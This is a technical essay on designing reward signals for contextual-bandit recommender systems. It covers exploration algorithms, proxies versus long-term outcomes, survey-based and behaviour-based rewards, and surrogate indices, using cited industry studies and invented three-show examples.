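# Designing reward signals for bandit systems: short-term proxies, long-term outcomes and competing stakeholders

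## What a bandit learns from, and why its reward has to be designed

A bandit is a learning system that repeatedly picks one action from a set of options and sees only that action's result. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payout rates can learn what a machine pays only by playing it, and each coin spent testing another machine can't go into the one that has paid best so far. One standard method, Thompson sampling, dates from 1933 and grew out of clinical trials (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, 2017). Web companies now use bandits to choose news stories, advertisements, push notifications and page layouts. The options are called arms, and the bandit's only objective is to maximize a number called the reward. Someone has to choose the reward for a deployed system, because it isn't given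 in advance as it is in a textbook problem.

### One recommendation, step by step

A streaming service might have room on its home page to recommend one of three shows, A, B or C. When a subscriber opens the app, the system collects information about her, such as her country, her device and the genres she watched last month, along with some features of the three shows. This information is the context, and a bandit that uses it is a contextual bandit. The system then picks one of the shows, which are the bandit's arms, and displays it. If it picks Show B, it records 1 if she clicks and 0 otherwise, then slightly adjusts its estimate of how likely subscribers like her are to click on Show B. It repeats this process for the next subscriber.

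Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) describe this cycle for the news box on Yahoo's front page in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*. They stress that the system gets no feedback on the arms it did not choose. In our example, it has no data on whether the Tuesday subscriber would have clicked on Show C.

A policy is the rule that maps a context to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A greedy policy always shows the arm with the highest estimated reward, so it can get stuck on a worse one. Russo and colleagues simulated three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and a learner that starts by assuming 0.5 for each. If the 0.7 arm succeeds on its first two tries, its estimate jumps above 0.5 and later settles near 0.7. The greedy learner then never tries the better arms, because its estimates for them are still 0.5. To avoid this, the system has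 to explore, which means sometimes choosing an arm that does not look best in order to learn more. The crudest method, ε-greedy, picks a random arm on a fixed share of visits. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), who built the bandit service behind Microsoft's MSN home page, report in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* that the share there was 33%.

Exploration costs reward in the short run, and regret measures the total cost of not having known the best arm from the start. Over T visits, with a*ₜ as the arm with the highest expected reward at visit t and aₜ as the arm the system actually chose, Li and colleagues define it as

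R(T) = E[Σ r(t, a*ₜ)] − E[Σ r(t, aₜ)]

where both sums run over the T visits. Regret comes in the units of the reward. A bandit that learns from clicks has its regret in clicks, and a low figure means only that it is collecting nearly as many clicks as it could.

Because the system chooses its own data, a careful log records the context x, the action a, the reward r and the probability p with which the policy chose that action on each visit. The probability lets an analyst estimate how a different policy would have done, which is called off-policy evaluation. In the simplest form, the analyst keeps the visits on which the new policy would have made the same choice as the old one, divides each reward by p, adds up the results and divides by the number of visits in the whole log. If the old policy chose Show C on 5% of visits, each of those visits counts twenty times in the estimate for a policy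 that always chooses Show C. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a good log also lets a team test a different reward on old data without running anything live. They also describe how such logs go wrong. MSN's editors sometimes locked a story into place, and a typical system would then record the editors' choice with the probability of the bandit's choice.

### Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds

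To explore, Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true average reward. On every visit it draws one plausible value per arm, shows the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's distribution with the result. When the reward is a click, each arm has a beta distribution with two parameters; a click adds one to the first parameter and a non-click adds one to the second. Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms. One has 600 successes in 1,000 tries, another has 400 in 1,000, and a new arm has two in five. Thompson sampling shows the 600-success arm on about 82% of visits, the new arm on about 18%, and the 400-success arm practically never, because its draw is almost never the highest. An ε-greedy rule would spend as many random trials on the 400-success arm as on the new one. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) recasts the method as an optimisation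 that weighs greediness against a measure of remaining uncertainty at each step.

An upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, adds a margin for uncertainty to each arm's estimated reward and picks the arm with the highest total. An arm with little data has a wide margin, so the rule tries it. As data accumulate, the margin shrinks and the choice depends more on the estimated reward. Li and colleagues extended the idea to contexts in LinUCB. This algorithm assumes that an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of the context features. Its margin is α√(xᵀA⁻¹x), where the matrix A summarises the contexts in which the system has shown that arm and α sets how strongly to explore. On more than 33 million logged Yahoo events, LinUCB gained 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit without context. It is still in use at the retailer Target, where Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026), in *Designing for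 the Next Click*, describe a system that picks and orders seven of 18 recommendation carousels on product pages. In a live test of almost two weeks, the system raised the click-through rate by 4.9% on the web and 2.4% in the app, compared with a fixed ordering.

### The present choice and the choices after it

Thompson sampling and UCB both maximise the reward of the current choice. Neither models how Tuesday's recommendation changes what the subscriber will want on Friday. Full reinforcement learning models this effect by treating the user as being in a state that each action can change, and it estimates the sum of all the rewards that follow.

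*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) applies this idea to podcasts at Spotify. Its central quantity is the expected total of a listener's remaining rewards if the system recommends a given podcast now and the existing policy makes every later decision. Counting later rewards matters because the podcasts people are most likely to try once are often not the ones they stick with. In one A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a system, the method raised listening time from recommendations by 81% over 60 days for the users it affected.

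Learning how a single recommendation affects long-term outcomes takes a lot of data. Maystre and colleagues compare the task to measuring what one unhealthy meal does to lifetime health. They made it manageable by assuming that recommendations work mainly through users' listening habits with particular shows. Their offline experiments suggest that this structure reduced the data they needed by a factor of as much as 120,000 compared with more generic methods, but few teams have such a structure available. Rath and colleagues chose a bandit as a middle ground between supervised ranking, which cannot try new orderings, and full reinforcement learning, which they found too complex and too demanding of data.

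A reinforcement learner can be given a modest reward each day and estimate the long-term total itself, but a bandit learns only from the single reward recorded for each recommendation, so that number has to account for long-term value. If a show that brings a subscriber back for weeks should count for more than one she abandons after ten minutes, the system has to record a higher reward for recommending it.

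### Where the reward comes from

The textbook treatment covers the reward only briefly. Russo and colleagues write it as r(y), where y is the observed outcome and r is "a known function that represents the agent's preferences". A deployed system observes many outcomes but has no known r. Clicks arrive within seconds, and minutes played arrive within the evening. A rating may never come, and a return visit or a cancellation may take weeks. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) treats recommendation as a contextual bandit and also separates immediate signals, such as skips, from delayed ones, such as a renewed subscription.

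The reward is sometimes easy to choose. One application that Agarwal and colleagues describe decides how many minutes to wait before rebooting an unresponsive cloud machine, and its reward is the negative of total downtime. The operator cares about downtime and knows it almost at once. Media and shopping teams lack a measure that captures what they care about as quickly, and they have chosen different rewards. Yahoo's news bandit learned from clicks. In *Reinforcement Learning for Recommendations and Search*, a survey of deployments, Yan (2021) reports that Netflix's bandit for choosing a title's artwork learned from minutes played, and that a reinforcement-learning news recommender at Microsoft learned from clicks plus a measure of how active users stayed, weighted at only 0.05.

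The choice of reward affects results. *Design and Evaluation of Whole-Page Experience Optimization for E-commerce Search* (2026) reports a live comparison of three rewards for laying out a page of search results. One had no term for customer satisfaction, another used the click-through rate to stand for it, and the third, which did best, used a purpose-built estimate tied to customers' spending over 12 weeks. Clicks are not always a poor guide, though. When MSN's bandit raised clicks on one part of the home page by more than 25% over two weeks, sessions per user and session length held steady or improved, although a two-week test cannot show what happens to customers over a year. At Target, orders rose along with clicks, by 2.8% on the web, but Rath and colleagues still list rewards built on purchases as future work.

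### Four demands on a reward

A good reward points toward the goal, arrives soon, responds to single actions, and reflects everyone whose interests count.

The goal, which practitioners call the north star, is usually a long-term outcome such as listening over 60 days or staying subscribed. A reward is aligned with that outcome if choices that raise the reward also improve the outcome. *GenRec* (2026), on a recommendation ranker at Netflix, warns that a model can favour immediate clicks over exploring the catalogue or keeping members.

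A bandit can learn only from results it already has, so its rewards need to arrive quickly. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, describe push notifications at the services marketplace Thumbtack, where the conversion that the business wants appears weeks after the message, too late to train on. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Impatient Bandits*, note that waiting several weeks for the full reward also slows learning in content recommendation. Uneven delays can also bias what the bandit learns. Agarwal and colleagues note that quick clicks on clickbait can make a system favor it for a while, because the positive rewards for slower articles have not yet arrived. Their service therefore holds every record for the same fixed time, ten minutes at MSN, before the learner sees it.

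A reward must also change measurably when a single action changes. Whether someone is still a subscriber after 60 days depends on hundreds of recommendations and on much that has nothing to do with the service, so the effect of any one show is too small to detect. Lee and colleagues treat this sensitivity as part of what they call learnability. They add that density, the share of events that carry any usable signal, matters too. A bandit whose reward is nearly always zero learns slowly even if the reward is otherwise well chosen.

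The remaining demand concerns stakeholders, the parties affected by the choices, who include users, creators or sellers, the operator and sometimes the public. Data can show whether clicks predict renewals, but it can't settle how much a new creator's chance of an audience should weigh against a subscriber's enjoyment.

These demands conflict. Sixty-day listening matches the goal by definition, but it is observed late and barely responds to a single recommendation. Clicks are quick and responsive, but they may favor recommendations that reduce long-term listening. Most designers therefore use a proxy reward, a quickly observed quantity that stands in for the long-term outcome.

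### Three shows

Suppose the streaming service wants subscribers to be active on more days, and counts the active days each show adds over the 60 days after a click. An impression is one display of a show to one subscriber, and subscribers who do not click add no active days. Show C comes from a new creator. The shows and their numbers are invented.

| Show | Click probability | Active days per click, over 60 days | Active days per impression | Rank by clicks | Rank by active days |
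|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 2 | 0.24 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0.08 | 5 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| C (new creator) | 0.05 | 6 | 0.30 | 3 | 2 |

Active days per impression equal the click probability times the active days per click. Over 1,000 impressions, Show A brings 120 clicks and 240 active days, while Show B brings 80 clicks and 400 active days. A bandit rewarded for clicks will settle on Show A, and its regret per visit, measured in clicks, will go to zero. But it will lose 160 active days per 1,000 impressions compared with choosing Show B. Even picking among the three shows at random would do better, averaging about 313 active days per 1,000 impressions. A better algorithm or more traffic would only make the bandit settle on Show A sooner.

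Show C ranks last on clicks and second on active days, behind B. Under either reward, a bandit that has learned the averages won't show it, so its new creator gets no audience. If the creator's interest is to count, the designer has to either include it in the reward, which means combining several objectives into one number (scalarisation), or impose it as a separate rule.

Click data is also available sooner than data on active days. When the subscriber opens the app on Tuesday evening, the service can already estimate the click probabilities from that week's traffic, but it won't have a full count of the active days that follow her click for another two months.

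## Stating the goal and listing what can be measured

A team starts designing a reward by writing down the long-term outcome it wants and the period over which it will count that outcome. It then lists who is affected, what each party wants, and every signal the system can record. The team needs these lists to judge whether a short-term signal such as clicks is an acceptable substitute for a long-term outcome such as active days.

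### The outcome and its time window

"Retention" is too loose a goal to train or test against. Three teams that wanted people to come back more often defined success quite differently. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues at Google, 2022) measured whether people who visited a large platform on only a few days per fortnight had become frequent visitors five months later. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues at Pinterest, 2026) looked for people who were active on at most one day a week for two weeks and then on at least three days a week for the next two. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta) counted people as retained if they watched more than a minimum number of recommended videos the next day, a threshold meant to exclude accidental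 visits.

The length of the measurement window determines which effects are counted. When the Google team followed users for ten months, those who became frequent visitors took a median of 14 weeks to do so. Some changed within a month, while others alternated between visiting more and less often for much longer. A two-week window would have missed most of these changes. A longer window delays the results, though, and allows more causes unrelated to the recommendations to affect them.

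For the streaming service with Shows A, B and C, a usable statement of the goal might be "the number of days, in the 60 days after a recommendation, on which the subscriber plays something for at least five minutes". This defines what counts as activity and the period over which it is counted.

### Who is affected, and what they want

The subscriber wants to spend her evenings watching things she won't regret. The creator of Show C wants a fair chance at an audience. The operator wants subscribers to renew and may also want them to try its games or live events. Some services would also consider the public's interests, because recommendations can spread harmful posts.

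Each of these goals needs a signal, but the usual logs lack signals for some of them. Clicks, plays and ratings all come from the subscriber, so they contain nothing about Show C if the system never displays it. The service has to count exposure itself, for example as the share of impressions that go to new creators. That number is immediately available and complete because the system's own choices produce it. Netflix does something similar for its catalogue. *GenRec* describes rewards that rebalance the ranker between films, games, live events and podcasts, and between titles at different stages of launch, alongside rewards for long-term satisfaction.

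### What each signal records

A media service can usually choose from eight kinds of signal about its users.

| Signal | What it shows | What it misses | When it arrives | How often it is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | The title, picture or position drew interest | Whether the item lived up to them | Seconds | Every impression, as a click or no click |
| Dwell time | How long the person stayed | Why she stayed; an unattended screen counts too | Minutes | Every click |
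| Completion | The share of the item she played | Regret; short items are easier to finish | By the end of the item | Every play |
| Explicit rating | A deliberate judgement | The views of the many who never rate | Minutes, or never | A minority of plays |
| Survey answer | A reply to a question the operator chose | People who ignore surveys | Minutes to days | A tiny fraction of plays |
| Hide or skip | Rejection at that moment | The reason, which may be only "not tonight" | Seconds | Skips are common, hides rare |
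| Return visit | She came back | Which recommendation, if any, brought her back | Hours to weeks | Every user, but not every recommendation |
| Renewal | She is still paying | Enjoyment; some people forget to cancel | The next billing date | Once per billing period |

Dwell time is most useful as a signal when it is very short. On Pinterest, tapping an image opens a larger view called a closeup. Closeups shorter than a second seldom lead to a save or another deliberate action, and people often leave the site right after them. Longer stays are harder to interpret. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, a 2025 Google paper, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues tried to predict how people would rate an item in a survey, and found that the time they had spent on it was a weaker predictor than the item's identity.

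Completion has a similar problem. The same team examined more than two million interactions that also had a survey rating from one to five. Higher ratings went with higher median completion, but completion varied widely within each rating. People who had finished the same share of an item reported quite different levels of satisfaction, so a bandit rewarded for completion would receive the same reward however satisfied they were.

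Ratings and surveys can show whether people liked an item, but few people supply them. Most users on Google's platform never like or dismiss anything, only about 2% respond to a survey, and roughly one interaction in several thousand gets an answer. The answers also aren't a random sample. Most were favourable, which Christakopoulou and colleagues suspect is partly because people respond when they have enjoyed something. Their survey also asked only about items people had consumed, so it gathered nothing on what they skipped. Meta's survey appeared at random after recommended videos, including skipped ones, and the team reweighted the answers so that the people who responded resembled those who didn't in age, region and activity.

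### Engagement as a measurement of value

Most of the signals in the table are forms of engagement, meaning things people do with an item. Using them as a reward assumes that they measure how much the item was worth to the person. Milli, Belli and Hardt argued in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021) that designers have to defend this assumption. They drew on measurement theory, the branch of social science concerned with whether a score measures what it is supposed to. Designers can't observe value directly, so they have to define it, model how it relates to behaviour they can observe, and then check whether the resulting number behaves as a measure of value should.

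Bakhshi and colleagues ran checks like these on a survey question about intention to return. It asked people how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The researchers first held eight interviews to find out whether people understood the question. Then they compared the answers with those to two established questions, which asked whether a video was worth the person's time and whether it matched their interests. The correlations were 0.63 and 0.58, high enough to suggest related ideas but low enough to suggest that the new question wasn't a duplicate. Answers to the new question also shared little information with likes, comments and watch time.

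The last check was whether the answers predicted behaviour. A model given each person's activity over the past 28 days and on the same day predicted next-day return with 78% accuracy. Adding the answer to the new question raised this to 83%, while adding the answer to either of the older questions made no significant difference. The new question also improved predictions for people with little history, raising AUC from 0.63 to 0.70. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who returned above one who did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

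To use the question in ranking, the team trained a simple model to predict the answer for any user and video. They boosted videos with a predicted probability of a favourable answer above 0.76, penalised those below 0.38, and left the other scores unchanged. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large (±0.026), and reports of objectionable content fell by 1.36%. The team notes that none of this establishes an effect on longer-run value.

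The question itself has another problem, because someone who scrolls compulsively and wishes she didn't could truthfully answer "very likely". The two older questions did not predict return, but "Was this video worth your time?" is arguably closer to what the subscriber wants. Which question is better depends on whether the stated goal is return or value, and predictive accuracy cannot settle which goal to choose.

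### Why retention makes a poor direct reward

If the operator wants subscribers to stay, it could in principle record a reward of 1 for each one who stays and 0 for each one who leaves. *GenRec*, a Netflix paper, rejects this because true long-term metrics are "noisy and delayed", and uses proxies learned from historical data instead.

The streaming service observes only each subscriber's total active days, not the days that a show added. Suppose those totals have a standard deviation of 15 days over a 60-day period, while showing B once instead of A adds an average of 0.16 active days. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16σ²/δ² people in each group to detect a difference of δ four times out of five, where σ is the standard deviation. Detecting the effect on active days would therefore take 16 × 15² / 0.16², or about 140,000 subscribers for each show, followed for two months.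 Detecting the difference in clicks, 0.12 for A against 0.08 for B, takes only about 900 subscribers per show, and the clicks can be seen the same day. However, A gets more clicks even though it leads to fewer active days.

Changes in retention are also rare. Of the two million infrequent visitors in Google's study, about 2.3% had become frequent visitors after five months, and at Pinterest about 4% of low-activity users made the shorter transition. A learner rewarded for such changes would receive almost only zeros. Using renewal as the reward creates the opposite problem, because a loyal subscriber renews whatever the system showed her, and every recommendation she received is then rewarded.

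Delay is the easiest of these problems to address. Methods such as the one by Zhang and colleagues update a forecast of the final outcome as partial results come in, but the outcome is still noisy and only weakly connected to any single recommendation.

In *GenRec*, Netflix uses separate reward models to estimate how strongly a short-term event is associated with long-term outcomes. The models give higher values to engagements that bring members back, lead them to explore more of the catalogue or keep them watching over time. Netflix combines these values with the rebalancing rewards into a single weight for each training example, and the ranker learns more from examples with larger weights. Reinforcement learning did even better in preliminary trials, but the team judged its training cost too high for now.

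A bandit can use the same idea by recording the estimated value of a click instead of 1. If the streaming service credits clicks on A, B and C with 2, 5 and 6 active days, the bandit settles on B instead of A. This works only if the credits reflect the shows' effect on viewing. If Show C attracts people who were already watching every night, a click on it will look valuable in the historical data even if the show changed nothing.

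In *From Hypothesis to Member Satisfaction*, Joshi, Kohli and colleagues (2024) address this problem of biased evidence at Netflix, where what people watch depends partly on what the page shows them. They decide which ideas to invest in by combining correlations, causal inference from observational data, and pooled results from past A/B tests. Each new test adds to the evidence for the next decision.

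Live tests matter because offline scores predict live results poorly. Offline, GenRec beat Netflix's existing ranker by about 1.6% on mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/position for the title each member later chose. In a four-week test on about a tenth of Netflix's traffic, the main live metric rose by 0.006%. That gain was statistically significant, but no one could have predicted its size from the offline result. The test replaced the whole ranking model, so it can't show how much the reward weights contributed.

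### Predicting the survey answers people didn't give

A team that trusts survey answers more than behaviour still has few of them. Christakopoulou and colleagues trained a model to predict the missing answers. Their recommender uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. They added a component that predicts, from the user's history and the item, whether the user would have rated the item four or five out of five.

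Both components use the same numerical descriptions of users and items, which the recommender learns from the much larger set of engagement data. The prediction component can use these descriptions but can't alter them, so the sparse survey data doesn't distort the recommender. Because most survey answers were favourable, a model could score well by predicting that everyone is satisfied. The team therefore gave unfavourable answers three to five times the weight in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the real mix of answers. This mix reflects only the people who replied, so the predictions will still be too favourable if satisfied people reply more often.

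The reward multiplies engagement by the predicted probability that the user is satisfied. Using the raw probability reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. It worked better to add a cut-off that sets the reward to zero unless the probability is above 0.75. For example, if engagement is measured in minutes, a 30-minute play with a 0.7 chance of satisfaction has a reward of 21 without the cut-off, and a 20-minute play with a 0.9 chance has a reward of 18. The system would therefore prefer the longer play, even though it is less likely to satisfy the user. With the cut-off, the longer play's reward drops to zero and the shorter play's stays at 18.

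In an A/B test lasting more than a month, engagement that users probably found satisfying rose by 0.23%, and engagement they probably found unsatisfying fell by 0.93%. Those two figures depend on another model's predictions of satisfaction, although the team built that model separately. The survey answers are better evidence. Five-star answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Dislikes also fell by 1.11% and dismissals by 3.03%, and neither was part of the satisfaction model. The test used a version of the same recommender rewarded for engagement alone as the baseline, so these changes can be attributed to the reward.

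### Behaviour that precedes more frequent visits

The alternative to surveys, which interrupt people, is to search the logs for behaviour that tends to come before the long-term outcome. The older example is the 2022 Google study, in which Wang and colleagues compared infrequent visitors who later became frequent ones with those who did not. They used measures such as the variety of topics people consumed, how often they repeated or finished items, and how soon they came back to the home page. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, used behaviour from the first four weeks to predict who would be visiting often five months later. Its AUC was 0.69 overall but only 0.57 to 0.63 within groups of people with similar activity, so part of its predictive power came from differences in how active people were to begin with.

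Two behaviours stood out in most of these groups, topic variety and quick returns to the home page, and each became a reward. The team measured variety by entropy, D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of a person's recent consumption that falls in topic i. The new reward is the old one multiplied by

exp[5 × (D after the item − D before it)]

A subscriber who has watched eight dramas and two comedies in the past fortnight has an entropy of 0.50. If she now watches a documentary, the entropy rises to 0.76 and the multiplier is about 3.7. If she watches a ninth drama instead, the entropy falls to 0.47 and the multiplier is about 0.88. If she doesn't watch the recommended item, the reward is zero, even if the item would have added variety.

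The home-page reward is blunter: it multiplies the original reward by 11 if the person watches the item, then soon returns to the home page and properly watches something else. In live tests, the variety reward raised a proxy for long-term visiting, with gains that grew during the experiment, and the home-page reward raised visiting frequency mainly among infrequent visitors. These tests justify the two rewards. The authors suggest that a behaviour which predicts well across many resampled groups of users is more likely to be a cause, but a correlation produced by a hidden common cause could be just as stable. Showing statistically that a proxy can stand in for an outcome requires stronger assumptions.

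Variety may also be hard to define as a reward. In the Google data, as people visited more, they watched more topics in total, but their viewing also became more concentrated on a few favourites. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest drew this distinction more sharply. They combined 174 measures of a day's activity into about a thousand candidates and looked for those that preceded a lasting rise in visits. They ran the analysis twice. In one version, they compared each measure with the person's own past values. In the other, they first divided the measure by the number of images the person had seen, then compared the result with that person's usual rate.

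Clicks and light contact with many categories were positive in the first version but negative in the second. People who scroll through many images click on more of them, so the raw count mostly reflected scrolling. Saving images, moving from one image to related ones, and exploring several categories in depth were positive in both versions. Google's entropy formula would reward a brief look at a new topic as much as a deep one, unless the reward it multiplies already accounts for depth.

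### Pinterest's three rewards

From this screening the Pinterest team built what it calls downstream rewards, which credit a recommendation for things that happen later in the same visit. Its first reward adds up the valuable actions that follow:

R = Σ γⁱ⁻¹ w(aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the action i steps after the recommendation, w is the value of that kind of action, and γ, which is at most 1, reduces the credit for later actions. If γ is 0.9 and saves and downloads each have a value of 1, a save at the second step and a download at the fourth give 0.9 + 0.729, or about 1.63. On Pinterest's home feed, a version of this reward based on downloads and screenshots raised the number of successful sessions by 0.36%. A session is successful if the person saves, searches, clicks or does something similar. Rewarding these actions could raise that measure without making anyone more loyal, so the 0.1% rise in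 weekly active users is better evidence of loyalty.

A second, negative reward penalises closeups that end almost at once and lead to no further action. The first live version set the limit at one second for everyone, and the home feed's overall metrics improved. Longer measurement then showed that retention and engagement were declining among occasional users, and that activity was moving to the home feed from other parts of the site. The team analysed the groups separately and found that occasional users who stay for half a second are already fairly likely to take further action. The second version kept the one-second limit for regular users, set a half-second limit for occasional ones and retuned the penalty's strength. In a month-long test, successful sessions rose by 0.16%, and the trends in active users were positive for both groups. Because the limit and the strength changed together,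 it is unclear from the test which change fixed the problem.

The third reward is for helping someone find a new interest. The system represents a person's interests as clusters of similar images, and an image counts as new if its similarity to every cluster is below 0.6. If the person engages with a new image, that example counts double in training. The share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%, and successful sessions rose by 0.1%.

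Trying this many definitions was practical because the team now stores each user's raw sequence of actions for the day and calculates the reward during training. At first it calculated each reward in advance and kept only the result, so any change to the time window or the list of actions meant rebuilding the data. The switch cut the time for a new idea to reach an experiment from about three weeks to about two days.

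## Choosing a short-term proxy for a long-term outcome

The behaviours that Google and Pinterest chose to reward tend to come before more frequent visits, but that alone doesn't make them valid proxies. Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. They often measure whether a drug shrinks a tumour because they can't wait to see whether patients live longer. Statisticians call the early measurement a surrogate, and they have worked out when it can replace the outcome.

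### Prentice's condition

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the standard condition in 1989. As Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, state it, a proxy is valid if, given its value, the action tells us nothing more about the long-term outcome. In symbols,

W ⊥ Y | S, X

where W is the action, Y the long-term outcome, S the proxy, X what we knew about the person beforehand, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

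Clicks fail this condition for Shows A, B and C. Subscribers who click on Show A add 2 active days on average, compared with 5 for Show B and 6 for Show C. Even when we know that a subscriber clicked, knowing which show she clicked on would help us predict how many active days she will add. The shows differ in what happens after the click, such as whether the story holds her attention, which a click does not measure.

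Athey and colleagues give a similar case from advertising. A retailer that has run only informative advertisements will find that people who click on them often later buy. If the retailer then runs a clickbait advertisement, a forecast based on clicks will overestimate the new advertisement's sales. Adding time spent on the retailer's site as a second proxy would probably reduce the error, because it helps separate interested visitors from those misled by the headline.

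### The surrogate paradox in the three shows

A proxy can be positively correlated with the outcome across individuals and still favour the wrong action, a problem called the surrogate paradox. Suppose the service displays the three shows equally often. About 8.3% of subscribers click, and they add 3.76 active days on average, while the rest add none. If every click on a show adds exactly that show's average number of days, the correlation between clicking and added days is 0.90. An analyst who looked only at individual subscribers would think clicks are an excellent proxy.

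The bandit chooses between shows, though, so it needs arm-level agreement: shows with more clicks should also add more active days. Spearman's rank correlation measures this as

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of shows and d is the difference between a show's two ranks.

| Show | Rank by clicks | Rank by active days | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
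| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. A bandit trained on clicks settles on Show A, the worst of the three. The correlation among individuals is high mainly because people who click differ from people who don't, but the bandit can only choose the show, not who clicks.

Lee and colleagues, whose push-notification proxy seemed to favour the wrong arms, simulated a more extreme case. They gave the worst of five arms the largest artificial boost to its proxy. The correlation between proxy and outcome was 0.77 among individuals but −1.0 across arms, and the policy that maximised the proxy did 50% worse than choosing at random. A real service would have to estimate each arm's averages, and with few arms the rank correlation is weak evidence. With three shows, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of −0.5 or lower half the time.

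The paradox can also arise when the action works entirely through the proxy. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that makes loyal subscribers watch much more and those close to cancelling watch slightly less. Total viewing rises, but so do cancellations, because the loyal subscribers would have stayed anyway. Loyalty affects both viewing and renewal, so historical data exaggerate how much extra viewing helps retention.

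### The surrogate index

A single proxy rarely captures everything an action does, so Athey and colleagues combine several into a surrogate index, the expected long-term outcome given the short-term ones:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here, s can include many short-term results. The index weights them by how well they predict the long-term outcome in past data, so the team doesn't have to choose the weights by judgement.

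Suppose the streaming service also records whether a subscriber who clicks plays a second episode within a week. Subscribers who play a second episode add an average of 11 active days, and the others add an average of 1, whichever show they chose. These numbers, also invented, reproduce the totals for all three shows.

| Show | Clicks per 1,000 impressions | Clickers who play a second episode | Active days |
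|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 12 | 108 × 1 + 12 × 11 = 240 |
| B | 80 | 32 | 48 × 1 + 32 × 11 = 400 |
| C | 50 | 25 | 25 × 1 + 25 × 11 = 300 |

Once we know whether a subscriber clicked and whether she played a second episode, the name of the show doesn't help us predict her active days. The pair of signals therefore meets Prentice's condition, although clicks alone do not.

To fit the index, the service trains a model to predict the 60-day outcome from the short-term results, using old data that contain both. These data don't need to record which action each person received. The service then applies the model to people in a new experiment and compares the average prediction for each action. If a new Show D gets 90 clicks and 30 second-episode plays in 1,000 impressions, the index predicts 60 × 1 + 30 × 11 = 390 active days. That puts Show D just behind Show B, and the service can make this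 comparison after a week instead of two months. A bandit could use the index directly, with a reward of 0, 1 or 11 for each impression.

The prediction is correct on average under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness.* In the new data, the choice of action doesn't depend on anything else that affects the results, apart from known background characteristics. Random assignment guarantees this.
- *Surrogacy.* The short-term results together meet Prentice's condition.
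- *Comparability.* People with the same background and short-term results have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in the old and new data. The old data must also cover the range of results that appears in the new.

Comparability can fail without anyone changing the model. If the service starts playing second episodes automatically, 90 of Show A's 120 clickers might now count as playing one. The index would predict 30 × 1 + 90 × 11 = 1,020 active days for Show A, even if the true number were still 240. The service can't detect such a failure from the data it normally has, because no person's record contains both the new action and the long-term outcome.

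Athey and colleagues also derive the size of the error when surrogacy fails. For a test of Show B against Show A, the true effect minus the estimated one is

E[(μ(S, B) − μ(S, A)) × ρ(S)(1 − ρ(S)) / (ρ(1 − ρ))]

where μ(S, B) is the expected outcome for people with proxy value S who saw Show B, ρ(S) is the share of people with that proxy value who saw Show B, and ρ is the share of everyone who did. Suppose the service uses clicks alone and displays each show to half the subscribers. Among those who click, Show B is worth 3 more days than Show A, and 40% of clickers saw Show B. Clickers make up 10% of subscribers, so the error is 0.10 × 3 × (0.4 × 0.6)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.288 days. The index estimates that Show B adds 0.128 fewer days per impression than Show A, when it really adds 0.16 more.

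A Californian job-training trial from the 1980s, with nine years of records, provided a test of the index on real data. One site, Riverside, served as the new experiment, and three other sites served as the old data. The training raised employment at Riverside by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The benefit faded over time, so the average effect over the first six quarters alone was higher, at 11.7 points. An index built from six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records gave an estimate of 6.1 points for the nine-year effect. With only one quarter of records, the estimate was 1.1 points.

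The full records also let the team test the assumptions. After six quarters, knowing whether someone had received the training added almost nothing to the surrogates' predictions, which is consistent with surrogacy. Comparability failed, because people at Riverside had long-term employment about one point lower than people elsewhere with the same early results. The index still came close, but it would be risky to assume that the violation will be as small elsewhere. If surrogacy is not assumed, the same six quarters of data are consistent with any effect between a loss of 18.6 points and a gain of 12.4.

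### Targeting discounts at the Boston Globe

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) used a surrogate index to choose which digital subscribers the *Boston Globe* should offer a discount to maximise revenue over three years. In an experiment on about 45,000 subscribers, 806 had their price cut from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The index predicted long-term revenue from six months of payments and the number of articles each subscriber read in 20 sections of the website. A policy trained on these predictions offered the discount to 21% of subscribers.

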